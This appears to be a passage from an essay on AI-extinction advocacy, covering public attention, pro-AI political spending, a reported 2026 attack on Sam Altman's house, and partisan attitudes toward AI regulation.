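In 2023 a member of the field warned that outreach might have succeeded too soon. If dangerous AI was still decades away, people would remember the alarm of 2023 as foolish by about 2028, just when the real danger was approaching and governments most needed to listen. The same person proposed saying plainly that nobody knew when dangerous AI would arrive, and working with people concerned about present harms, who might look right in the meantime. Others replied that AI would keep making impressive progress, so the public was unlikely to conclude that there had been nothing to worry about. Sceptics of that reply expected people to enjoy AI's benefits and see little harm.

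So far the evidence fits the reply better. The incidents of 2026 made the earlier warnings look more reasonable, and concern increased. But attention did fade between the two surges. Wilson complained in 2025 that the risk of extinction had mostly dropped out of major media coverage. Campaigners had to win back people's interest, but they did not have to overcome widespread ridicule.

Publicity has also coincided with heavy spending by opponents of regulation. The Center for AI Safety's *Big Tech Launches $100 Million pro-AI Super PAC* reported in 2025 that executives and investors were putting more than $100 million into political campaigning. Leading the Future, a network backed by AI executives and venture capitalists, has since reported raising more than $75 million and claims $140 million. Even $75 million is about nine times what MIRI planned to spend in 2026. The companies would probably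 have spent large sums without the publicity, because rules on data centres, copyright or children's safety also threaten their profits.

Violence is the most serious possible harm. Transformer reported that someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco early on 10 April 2026. Police arrested a twenty-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters. He had written online about extinction from AI and reportedly posted 34 messages on the public chat server of the campaign group PauseAI. PauseAI condemned the attack and all forms of violence. Within two days, police also arrested two other people, reportedly unconnected to the man, over shots fired at the house.

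If the allegations are true, warnings about extinction may have helped convince one young man that an attack was justified. Many of the strangers who cheered online seem to have done so because they hate rich executives, so a campaign about corporate power carries its own risk. Transformer argues that a broad, organised movement would make violence less likely by giving angry people something else to do, and notes that decades of climate activism have not led to the attacks one might have expected. Careless language is still dangerous in any movement. The Center for AI Safety parted with its director of public engagement, John Sherman, about two weeks after hiring him, when recordings surfaced of him saying that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn the laboratories down. He later said he regretted the words.

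The American parties do not yet clearly divide over AI. *Majority of voters say risks of AI outweigh the benefits* (Smith, 2026) reported on a March NBC News poll in which voters did not think either party was handling the issue well. There are signs that this could change. Two days after Coxon resigned, the conservative site Townhall published *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher* (Bolt, 2026), whose headline said the story had become "a lot more complicated". Both politicians who introduced the superintelligence bill are on the left, and conservatives may come to judge the cause by its sponsors.

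Conservatives in the Engagious groups distrusted regulation in general but grudgingly accepted particular rules. Some of the men worried that American rules would leave China unrestricted, and most of those men favoured a binding international agreement. A bill that named a few dangerous practices and tied American limits to Chinese ones might therefore win votes that a general ban could not.
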